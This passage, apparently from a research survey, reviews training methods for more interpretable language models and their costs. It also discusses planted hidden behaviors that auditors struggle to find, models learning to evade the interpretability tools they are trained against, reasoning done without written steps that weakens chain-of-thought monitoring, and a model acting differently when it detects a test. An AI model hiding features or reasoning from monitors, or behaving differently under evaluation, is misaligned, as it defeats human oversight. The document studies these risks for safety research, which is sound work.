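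Apart from the blended version and the students, no training method made the behavior consistently easy or hard to find. The ranking changed with the behavior, the base model and the auditing tool. Adding unrelated data to OLMo's training made the behavior harder for the oracle to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about as hard in four. The submarine behavior was generally harder to find when a language model wrote the training examples from scratch instead of adapting them from an existing dataset, even with the same objective and a similar rate of behavior. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, but this was tested only for cake baking.

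These percentages measure how easily an auditor can detect one behavior, not how many of a model's features people can name. A model might have a clear feature for submarines from pretraining, and post-training might only connect that feature to military topics. The feature would stay inactive on a prompt about bedtime stories, and the auditor would find nothing. Conversely, the oracle could identify a behavior from a faint difference spread over most of a layer, without any readable feature.

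Szablewski and colleagues ran a smaller test with a standard SAE on twelve Gemma models, measuring what share of the active features had labels related to the planted behavior. The results depended heavily on the prompts. On general prompts, only one model scored above the noise level, at 6.2% against 5.7%. On prompts about military topics that did not mention submarines, all five of the submarine models they tested scored above the noise level.

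## Training methods that add pressure for readable features

Developers can keep a network's main task and still push it towards readable features. One way is to add a term to the loss,

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda R,$$

where $R$ measures something undesirable inside the network and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Another is to leave the loss alone and change the architecture, for example so that only a few neurons can be active at once. Developers can also restrict the weights after each training step. Most of the measured results for language models come from changes to the architecture or the weights, with ordinary next-token prediction as the objective.

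### An activation function that favors single neurons

An early attempt used the softmax linear unit, or SoLU. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, put it in place of the usual nonlinearity in a transformer's feed-forward layers:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\, \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

Large activations suppress small ones. In a layer of four neurons, a feature on one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A feature of the same length spread over all four, (2, 2, 2, 2), becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of its original length.

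Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, after the SoLU recovered almost all of the lost performance. The resulting models, with up to 50 billion parameters, performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size and trained less than 1% slower.

Raters then looked at the strongest activations of 60 neurons from each model, without knowing which model they came from. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons that seemed to have a single meaning was about 35% without SoLU and 60% with it. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons that could be due to chance. A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two versions, so the normalization may account for part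 of the improvement.

The normalization also gives spread-out features a way back. For any positive number $\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{LN}(\alpha x) = \mathrm{LN}(x),$$

so a pattern that SoLU has shrunk can return to full size before the next layer reads it. One neuron seemed to track the words "left" and "right", especially when they described parts of the body. After normalization, its weak activations were much more likely to have nothing to do with these words. Elhage and colleagues suspect that SoLU makes some features easier to read while hiding others in small activations. They later became more pessimistic about their ratings too, because the raters had seen only strong activations.

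### A limit on active neurons

A stricter method sets small activations to exactly zero, so that no later step can enlarge them. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a language model with feed-forward layers of the form

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\, \mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\, x)),$$

where TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Their main model has five layers with 8,192 neurons each, and only eight neurons per layer can be active on any token. It learned next-token prediction from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories. The researchers compared it with dense models, which have no limit on active neurons. A language model described 100 neurons from each model, then used the descriptions to pick out passages that activated them.

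| Model | Neurons per layer | Naming score (guessing gives 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The sparse model scored 43% higher than the dense model with the same loss, and its score was more than three times as far above chance. Width explains little of this gain, because the dense model with 8,192 neurons scored only 0.667. All four models had the same objective and data, so the limit on active neurons must account for most of the gain.

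Part of the gain may come from ignoring weak activations rather than learning better features. When Ye and colleagues kept only the ten most active neurons in ordinary language models, naming scores rose without retraining. Scoring the dense TinyStories models the same way would show how much the training contributed.

The sparse model's predictions also depended on few neurons. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it gave "eat" a probability of 98%. When the researchers set all but eleven neurons to zero, the model kept 95% of that probability. Removing those eleven cut the probability to a fifth, while removing eleven random neurons hardly changed it. One of the eleven tracked hunger, and setting it to a strongly negative value made "eat" less likely and verbs such as "spin" more likely. In 14 of 15 further examples, at most 50 neurons were enough to preserve 95%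 of the probability, with a median of 12. In all of these examples, the next word was easy to predict.

The cost is width. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense model to reach the same loss, and it has to compute every activation before it can select the largest eight. Across 35 models, the loss roughly followed

$$L \approx 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. By this formula, reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant. But very wide, very sparse models waste capacity. With 16,384 neurons per layer and eight active, 22.9% of neurons almost never activated.

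### Compressing a readable layer

The sparse model also let Korznikov and colleagues observe superposition in a network trained on real text. They trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the middle layer's outputs from the same inputs. This smaller layer left about 8% of the variance in the outputs unexplained.

For each sparse neuron, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the dense activity that occurred at the same time. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's activity. One dense neuron combined four unrelated patterns: body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time. The dense neurons' weights also resembled weighted averages of the sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled baseline.

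Two layers can compute nearly the same function even though one has readable neurons and the other has neurons that mix several features. This is direct evidence that, for the same task, a layer's width and its limit on active neurons can determine whether its neurons are readable.

Sparse neurons that were often active together also mapped to similar groups of dense neurons. Some similarity is inevitable because the measure averages the dense layer's activity over the tokens on which a sparse neuron is active, and two neurons that are often active together share many of those tokens. The result may therefore conflict less than it seems to with the toy models of superposition, which tended to separate features that were often active together.

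The known neurons can also be used to test SAEs. An SAE with the right number of entries, trained on the sparse layer's outputs, found directions with an average cosine similarity of only 0.465 to the real ones. A transcoder, which is trained to reproduce the layer's computation, reached 0.709. Extracting features after training can therefore miss much of the structure, even when a layer is exactly as sparse as the SAE assumes.

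### Sparse activations in larger models

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, applied a similar idea to models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Before each feed-forward layer, their ParityTransformer rewrites the activations as a combination of a few directions from a very long list. The layer receives only this combination, so every feature it uses must be one of the active directions. SAEs don't guarantee this, because researchers fit them after the model is trained.

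Storing a list of learned directions would take a lot of memory, so the model calculates each direction from its index number. In the largest model, any two directions have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.04. Most features are therefore localized in the list of directions but not in individual neurons.

The 1.3-billion-parameter model needed 20 billion tokens to reach about the same loss that a dense model reached with 3 billion, and each token took 22% longer. Together, these differences imply about eight times as much training compute. Mack and colleagues estimate 8–14 times as much.

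The ParityTransformer has features built into the model. Researchers could change its answers on three standard tasks by editing fewer features than they needed to edit with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a dense model. But its features scored lower on automated naming, at 0.80 compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for two types of SAE.

Sparsity can be added without making training less efficient. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) replaced feed-forward layers with large pools of very simple neurons, from which a small gating network selects a few for each token. With equal compute, these models, at sizes up to 4 billion parameters, predicted text better than ordinary dense models. Schug examined readability only in a four-layer model trained on TinyStories. Its gating network selected similar groups of neurons across names, and similar groups across punctuation marks. This shows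 that the groups are somewhat organized, but not that individual neurons have meanings people can name.

### Sparse weights

A limit on active neurons does not restrict how many connections each neuron has. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections instead. Their models minimized the usual next-token loss under the condition

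$$\lVert \theta \rVert_0 \leq s,$$

where $\lVert \theta \rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero weights. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit during training until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

Unlike ordinary weight decay, this limit favors particular coordinates, because rotating them would usually turn one connection into several. The researchers also allowed only a quarter of the activations to be nonzero, so the results do not come from sparse weights alone.

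The models learned from Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task, replacing all other activations with their averages. Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same overall loss. One circuit, which closes a string with the matching quotation mark, uses one neuron to detect opening quotation marks and another to distinguish single from double ones.

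Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that very long lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model made these mistakes, as did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for a circuit than its small size, because a search for small circuits can find misleading ones.

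*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 replication, suggests that a readable circuit may not reflect how the model works. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than dense models on two of three language tasks, and some did on the third. But the circuit search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. That circuit needed about 30 components to exceed 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she".

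Some components also had different roles in the circuit and the full model. On another pronoun task, many circuits failed almost completely on a type of prompt that the full model usually got right. The replication removed activations by setting them to zero instead of their averages, which usually gave smaller circuits. The Sparse Transformer experiments also set activations to zero, so the same caution applies to their 12-neuron circuits. These results show a flaw in the search for circuits, but they don't show that training with sparse weights fails to make a model more readable.

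Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by testing one weight at a time. They removed the weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring it only elsewhere recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

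In a sparse model, 9.6% of the nonzero weights had a short description that reliably passed a test on new text, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture and training stories. In a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, the figure was 15%. Sparse weights therefore help, but most of the remaining weights still have no reliable short description.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100–1,000 times as much compute for training and use as dense models of similar ability. Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights improved its loss and its circuits, but they struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still describe this scaling problem as a challenge in their November 2026 survey. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and learned translations between the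 two models' activations. Changing the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark then changed which mark the dense model predicted.

Pruning a finished model may not bring the same benefit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier, a vision transformer, then trained it further to recover accuracy. The remaining weights formed more separate groups, but the circuits for recognizing individual classes grew by 0.57–0.84 percentage points, from 15% of the network's components. Developers may need to impose sparsity while the features form, although the two studies also differ in the type of data and in how many weights they removed.

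### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A sparse network can still learn features that nobody can name. A concept bottleneck avoids this by assigning the names before training. The network first estimates a list of concepts that people have chosen, then makes its prediction from those estimates. A typical loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_j \ell(c_j, \hat{c}_j),$$

where $c_j$ is the correct label for concept $j$, $\hat{c}_j$ is the network's estimate, and $\ell$ penalizes the difference. This method changes both the architecture and the loss.

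A unit trained to represent a named concept can still carry other information, which is called leakage. Suppose a network has to distinguish sparrows, eagles and dogs, but its only concept is "has wings". It could output 0.99 for sparrows, 0.91 for eagles and 0.02 for dogs. All three outputs correctly indicate whether the animal has wings, but the next layer can use the difference between 0.99 and 0.91 to separate the two birds.

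Ordinary training favors this arrangement. If $\ell$ is cross-entropy, outputting 0.91 instead of 0.99 for eagles raises the average concept loss on birds by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-\log 0.91 + \log 0.99) \approx 0.042.$$

If sparrows and eagles are equally common, guessing between them adds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to the task loss. Leakage therefore lowers the total loss unless $\lambda$ is above about 16. Even a larger $\lambda$ might not prevent it, because the network could use a smaller gap, such as the one between 0.99 and 0.98. Rounding each estimate to 0 or 1 would prevent this leakage, but then the network could not tell the birds apart without another concept.

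Leakage also makes the bottleneck less useful for inspection. The name "has wings" correctly predicts when the unit is active, so the unit would pass an ordinary naming test. But raising its value from 0.91 to 0.99 would change the answer from eagle to sparrow, even though both birds have wings.

Language models face a further problem, because no short list of concepts covers everything that helps to predict text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this with Steerling, a model that has more than 100,000 concepts. Its bottleneck is additive, so concepts contribute separately to a sum. Designs of this kind can also include a residual, a part with no assigned meaning:

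$$h = \sum_j \hat{c}_j d_j + r.$$

The residual $r$ can preserve accuracy when the concepts are incomplete, but it can also carry information that belongs to a named concept. Switching off that concept might then have little effect.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares several ways of treating the residual in very small, four-layer language models with 623 concepts. The ordinary model has 4.21 million parameters, a basic concept bottleneck has 4.92 million (17% more), and a small version of Steerling has 6.07 million (44% more). Developers also need a source of concept labels.

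### A separate goal for each neuron

Infomorphic neurons replace the single loss for the whole network with a goal for each neuron. Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning*, give every neuron two kinds of input. The receptive input $R$ carries the data, and the contextual input $C$ carries guidance, such as the correct label. They divide the information in the neuron's output $Y$ into five parts:

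$$H(Y) = I_{\text{unq}}(R) + I_{\text{unq}}(C) + I_{\text{red}} + I_{\text{syn}} + H(Y \mid R, C).$$

Each of the first two terms measures information that only one input provides. The redundant part $I_{\text{red}}$ is available from either input, while the synergistic part $I_{\text{syn}}$ is available only from both together. For example, if the output shows whether the two inputs differ, most of its information is synergistic. The last term is randomness in the output that the inputs don't explain.

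Developers choose which parts of its information a neuron should increase. For classification, the natural choice is the redundant part, because this rewards the neuron for signaling what the image and the label have in common. Makkeh and colleagues used suitable goals to train simple networks for supervised, unsupervised and memory tasks.

This method makes a neuron's goal readable, but not necessarily its feature. We might know that a neuron signals something shared by the image and the label without knowing whether it tracks fur, color or a mixture. The method also changes the learning rule and the type of neuron, so we can't isolate the effect of the goals. Makkeh and colleagues describe these networks as a first step towards larger ones.

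### Keeping old features during fine-tuning

Developers can also add a loss term that preserves features a model already has. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, trained an SAE on CLIP's image representations, froze it, and used it while fine-tuning CLIP to classify images. They added the penalty

$$\lambda_1 \lVert \Delta r - W_d\, \Delta s \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{p} \sum_{k \,:\, s_k^0 = 0} |s_k|.$$

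Here $\Delta r$ is the change in the representation of an image, $\Delta s$ is the change in its $p$ SAE entries, and $W_d$ contains the SAE's directions. The first term penalizes changes that the SAE cannot express. The second penalizes entries that are active now but were inactive on the same image before fine-tuning ($s_k^0 = 0$). For instance, the model can stop misclassifying a fire truck as a pickup by strengthening its existing feature for ladders and weakening the one for red paint.

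After ordinary fine-tuning, only 19% of the active SAE features matched those of the original model. This figure probably overstates the loss of features, because the old SAE no longer fitted the new representations at all. A simple penalty on $\lVert \Delta r \rVert^2$ kept the SAE accurate and raised the match to 67%, which still left room for features to change. Morelli and colleagues' own penalty matched or exceeded earlier fine-tuning methods on ImageNet and altered versions of it. A different tool would be a better check of whether the features stayed the same, since training has optimized the model to appear unchanged when measured with this SAE.

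### Comparing the costs

These methods limit different things, and researchers have measured their benefits in different ways.

| Method | What it changes | What it limits | Largest model tested | Gain in readability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU | Architecture | Small and spread-out activations | 50 billion parameters | Neurons with an apparent meaning rose from 35% to 60%, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model | Almost none after normalization, which may hide features |
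| Sparse Transformer | Architecture | Active neurons | Five layers, 8,192 neurons each | Naming score of 0.866 instead of 0.605 | Eight times as many neurons for the same loss |
| ParityTransformer | Architecture, with optional loss terms | Active directions | 1.3 billion parameters | Fewer edits needed than with SAEs, but lower naming scores | 8–14 times the training compute |
| Gated linear neurons | Architecture | Neurons used for each token | 4 billion parameters, but four layers for readability | Similar words use similar groups of neurons | Better predictions for the same compute |
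| Sparse weights | Weights after each training step | Connections | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Circuits about 16 times smaller | 100–1,000 times the compute |
| Concept bottleneck | Architecture and loss | Meanings of units | Steerling, with over 100,000 concepts | Units have names from the start | Concept labels, more parameters and possible leakage |
| Infomorphic neurons | Loss, learning rule and type of neuron | Information each neuron carries | Simple networks | Each neuron has a readable goal | A separate learning rule, untested in large models |
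| SAE penalty | Loss | New features during fine-tuning | CLIP | Changes are easier to describe with the original SAE | Training an SAE and running the original model during fine-tuning |

The compute figures are not directly comparable. The estimate for sparse weights includes extra compute because current hardware runs scattered connections inefficiently, which better software might reduce. The Sparse Transformer's eightfold figure measures neurons rather than training time. SoLU appears to need the least extra compute, but its gain in readability was weakest in the 50-billion-parameter model, and researchers have not rated the neurons of the other sparse designs at that size.

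## Choosing a training setup that keeps a model inspectable

A developer who plans to pretrain a model on text and then use reinforcement learning has already chosen the main training objectives. Some of the remaining decisions could make the model easier to inspect while requiring few extra resources.

### Decisions before and during training

The cheapest measure is probably to save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 GB, so 50 checkpoints need 10 TB. Storing them costs almost nothing compared with training. An auditor with a checkpoint from before each stage can look for what that stage changed. In the model-organism study, Szablewski and colleagues found that their tools worked better when the altered model could be compared with its original, at least where the results could be distinguished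 from noise. They note that many of the most advanced models have no obvious reference model. They also expect behaviors learned earlier in training to be harder to find, though they tested only post-training. This is a reason for developers to save checkpoints throughout pretraining as well as at the end of it.

Data variety may matter more in the reinforcement learning stage than in pretraining, because general text is already varied, while a set of math problems with one required answer format is narrow. If the diversity hypothesis from game-playing agents holds for language models, adding other kinds of problems could help keep the model's features readable, but this is untested.

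Developers can also leave data out of training. Barez and colleagues describe Deep Ignorance, a project that removed text related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, so an auditor has one less thing to search for. But in one study, deleting some people's personal information from the training data made a model memorize more of what remained.

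The order of training can affect where a model stores what it learns. Barez and colleagues cite work in which a model that saw one task before another during pretraining formed separable circuits for them, which made later refusal training more targeted. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes a common training sequence for reasoning models, in which supervised fine-tuning on long written solutions is followed by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, supervised fine-tuning added more new features than reinforcement learning, so auditors should inspect the first stage at least as closely as the second. A short reinforcement learning run may change little besides formatting, which Du and colleagues' model learned first.

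Distillation, which trains a model on the answers of another model (the teacher), saves compute but made planted behaviors much harder to find. Mixing in unrelated data lowered the activation oracle's success by an average of 17.4 percentage points when the teacher had learned from conversations but raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher had learned from documents, so it was not a reliable remedy. Developers who distill a model should keep the teacher and inspect it too, since the same behavior may be easier to find there.

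Most changes to the architecture have to come before pretraining, but attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, can be made sparser afterward. Barez and colleagues describe a way to fine-tune a finished language model so that each attention head reads from only a few tokens. Performance stayed close to the original, and diagrams of how features affect one another were easier to analyze. Developers can also use gradient routing during training so that data about a chosen concept updates only a designated part of the network. This directly controls where a feature forms, but developers have to choose the concept in advance.

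### Readability by design or better tools

Some researchers want developers to go further and make readability a goal of training. Barez and colleagues attribute the most ambitious version of this view to Leo Gao, first author of the work on sparse weights. Its proponents argue that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures, so researchers should aim for a complete account of how a model works and measure progress towards it. Stella Biderman and co-workers also treat training as the best time to act, though their position doesn't require sparse networks. They argue for studying and shaping training so that unwanted behavior doesn't develop, instead of suppressing it afterward.

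The best argument for training a network to be readable is that tools applied afterward always leave something out. For example, the part of a network's activations that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct could contain the feature that matters. Building a readable bottleneck into the network avoids this problem because the network can only use information that passes through it. However, the sparse language models with the clearest gains in readability need many times the compute of ordinary ones. A developer with a fixed budget would have to accept a much less capable model, and competitors might not accept that tradeoff.

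Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, favors working on problems that researchers can test on today's models. He argues in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that because models have improved, researchers can now study far more of these problems and get better feedback from experiments. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs of a test. Researchers found a direction that suppressed this awareness and used it to see how the model would otherwise behave, without needing a full explanation of the mechanism.

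This approach doesn't reduce capability, and it applies to the models people use. Robert Wiblin, summarizing an interview with Nanda, reports that simple probes have outperformed more elaborate techniques, while SAEs have fallen short of early expectations. But a probe finds only properties that someone thought to look for. If tools improve more slowly than models, a developer who relies on future tools may have to release a model before anyone can inspect it properly.

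A developer could instead train a small readable model beside the main one and learn a mapping between their activations, as Gao and colleagues did with a sparse and a dense model. Only the small model has to be readable, so the main model keeps its full ability. Training the small model could still take a lot of compute. If it has to match a dense model trained with 0.1% of the main model's compute, and sparsity multiplies the compute needed by 100 to 1,000, it would take 10–100% as much compute as the main model. The small model would also be least useful for understanding abilities that only the main model has, which may be the ones an auditor most needs to understand.

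These approaches can be combined. Based on the compute figures, a developer who needs a competitive model now is better off with ordinary pretraining, saved checkpoints and good tools. For now, sparse models are more useful as research subjects, and perhaps for narrow tasks where a small model is good enough.

### Rewarding a good inspection score

Adding an inspection score to the loss seems like a cheap way to get a readable model. The danger is that training may improve the score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Suppose a tool detects an unwanted feature, and the developer trains on

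$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda S,$$

where $S$ is the tool's reading. If the feature helps with the task, removing it might raise the task loss by 0.3. Representing the same information in a form that the tool doesn't recognize might raise it by only 0.01. Both changes reduce $S$, so training favors the second. The tool then reports that the feature is gone while the model still uses it, and the developer has lost a working instrument as well as failing to solve the problem.

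Likewise, a network trained to raise a general readability score could keep easily named features in the parts the tool measures and do much of its computation elsewhere. SoLU seems to have caused something like this by accident, though it changed the architecture and did not reward any score.

Selecting models by their readability scores makes those scores less reliable, though not as much as training on them does. If a developer trains 20 equally readable models, scores each with a noisy tool and keeps the best, the winner's score will overstate its readability by about 1.9 standard deviations of the tool's noise on average. Developers should therefore keep at least one tool out of both training and model selection and use it only for the final check, although it may share blind spots with the other tools.

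For these reasons, some people in AI safety call using interpretability in training "the most forbidden technique", and some have criticized the company Goodfire for investing in it. Nanda disagrees in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Nanda doesn't know whether using such methods on the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but thinks they could be very helpful for safety and that it would be a mistake not to find out. Nanda also expects little use of them soon, because AI companies would have to change highly optimized training systems. A commenter doubts this and asks whether adding them in post-training would be fairly simple.

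The disagreement is partly about which uses of an interpretability tool count as training against it. Barez and colleagues describe persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Before fine-tuning, researchers can use these vectors to flag training examples likely to strengthen a trait. This gives the model much less incentive to fool the tool than a loss term does, because the model isn't rewarded for changing the tool's reading. The tool can still miss harmful examples, but training doesn't directly optimize the model to exploit its mistakes.

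### Readable features and readable reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This gives developers another way to check a model, but readable reasoning is separate from readable features. The CoinRun agent had features that people could name even though it produced no text, and a language model can write clear reasoning even if most of its neurons are unreadable. The chain of thought may also leave out computations that affected the answer.

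Training can affect a model's reasoning text and its internal features differently. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining could solve more without written reasoning. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, the usual pretraining objective, so this ability tends to grow as developers get better at reducing that loss. Some architectural changes also increased it. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase a model's ability to control what its reasoning text contains. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect signs that a model will be harder to monitor through its reasoning.

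In Shi and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, reinforcement learning created few new features. These results suggest that reinforcement learning could make the reasoning text less reliable while leaving most features in place, though no study has measured both effects in the same models. The effect on the text is also unsettled. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that control over reasoning text fell quickly with more post-training in two families of open models. The kind of post-training may matter more than its length.

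The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. If models reason more without writing it out, developers will have to rely more on features, whether or not those features have become easier to read.

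Researchers are also trying to train models to write more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra post-training stage that rewards mutual information between the reasoning $C$ and the model's output $Y$:

$$I(C; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output and $H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty left after reading the reasoning. If a model gives two answers equally often, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the reasoning always makes one answer 90% likely, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning provides 0.53 bits. The method doesn't reward the model for satisfying a monitor, which avoids the most direct form of the problem with inspection scores. It made reasoning easier to monitor in three models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. In models that hadn't been altered this way, it also helped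 probes predict unsafe answers, so one objective can sometimes improve both the text and what tools can read from the activations. But a probe's success doesn't show that the features are localized or nameable.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere asked developers to consider how their decisions affect reasoning text. Some developers now have figures they could use for this. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover calls on all leading AI companies to publish how their models' perplexity relates to what the models can do without written reasoning. A developer could track feature scores over the same checkpoints to see whether the scores rise or fall as the loss improves.

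### An experiment to isolate the objective

None of the studies so far shows how much the objective itself affects both localization and nameability in language models. A better experiment would train models with the same architecture on the same text, in the same order, with four objectives:

- predicting the next token;
- predicting the next four tokens at once;
- filling in a missing passage, which the researchers move to the end of the text so that the model can still read from left to right;
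- predicting the next token with an added contrastive loss that matches neighboring passages.

All four objectives work in an ordinary left-to-right transformer, so the effect of the objective isn't mixed up with the effect of reading direction, as it was in earlier comparisons. All four also produce models that can predict the next token, though some will probably teach this faster than others. The researchers should therefore save checkpoints and compare the models twice, once after equal compute and once at equal next-token loss.

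Reinforcement learning needs a separate comparison because the model writes its own training text. Researchers could train one copy of a pretrained model with reinforcement learning on math problems and save every answer. They could then train a second copy on the correct answers with the ordinary next-token loss, and a third on pairs of correct and incorrect answers with DPO. All three copies would learn from the same set of answers, though each objective would use them differently. The researchers would again match the copies on accuracy, much as Szablewski and colleagues matched their models on how often a planted behavior appeared.

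Every model should go through the same set of tests:

| Question | Test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Are features localized? | Count the neurons a probe needs to predict labeled properties | The same layer after a random rotation |
| Can people name the neurons? | Score descriptions on random examples | An untrained copy of the model |
| Can people name features spread over many neurons? | Score SAE features at equal reconstruction quality | An SAE trained on the untrained copy |
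| Does the model use the features? | Edit them and measure the change in its predictions | Equally strong edits to random features |
| Can an auditor find something unexpected? | Search for a planted behavior | A model without the behavior |

Barez and colleagues recommend judging interpretability methods on five dimensions, including stability and causal validity, because no single one is enough. Researchers comparing training objectives should likewise report each test separately, because an objective might produce features that are more localized but harder to name, and an average score would hide this.

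It would also help to add invented facts, such as descriptions of places that don't exist, to the training text at known frequencies. Researchers could first use a probe to confirm which places the model learned, then check how often each tool finds a feature for those places.

The cost of training depends mostly on the model's size. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The estimates below assume 20 tokens per weight, a modern GPU that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, and a price of $3 per GPU-hour.

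| Model size | Tokens | GPU-hours per run | Runs | Total GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 83 | 40 (four objectives, ten random seeds) | 3,300 | $10,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 4,100 | 6 (two objectives, three random seeds) | 24,500 | $74,000 |

The smaller models should come first because they allow more repeats. With three runs per objective, the average scores of two objectives must differ by about 2.3 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.94 for ten runs. Training the larger models could then show whether the biggest difference persists, since size also affects localization. In the Pythia models, features occupied fewer neurons on average as the models grew.

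The post-training comparison would take less compute if it started from an existing model such as OLMo2-1B, whose training data and methods are public. Szablewski and colleagues have trained 157 altered models of about this size, so an experiment on this scale is practical.

Inspecting the models could take as much compute as training them. Barez and colleagues report that training cross-layer transcoders, which imitate a model's feed-forward layers with sparse features, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters. At 3,000 GPU-hours per model, transcoders for six of the larger models would take another 18,000 GPU-hours. Researchers could use less compute by training simpler SAEs on a few layers, as long as they choose the layers before seeing the scores.
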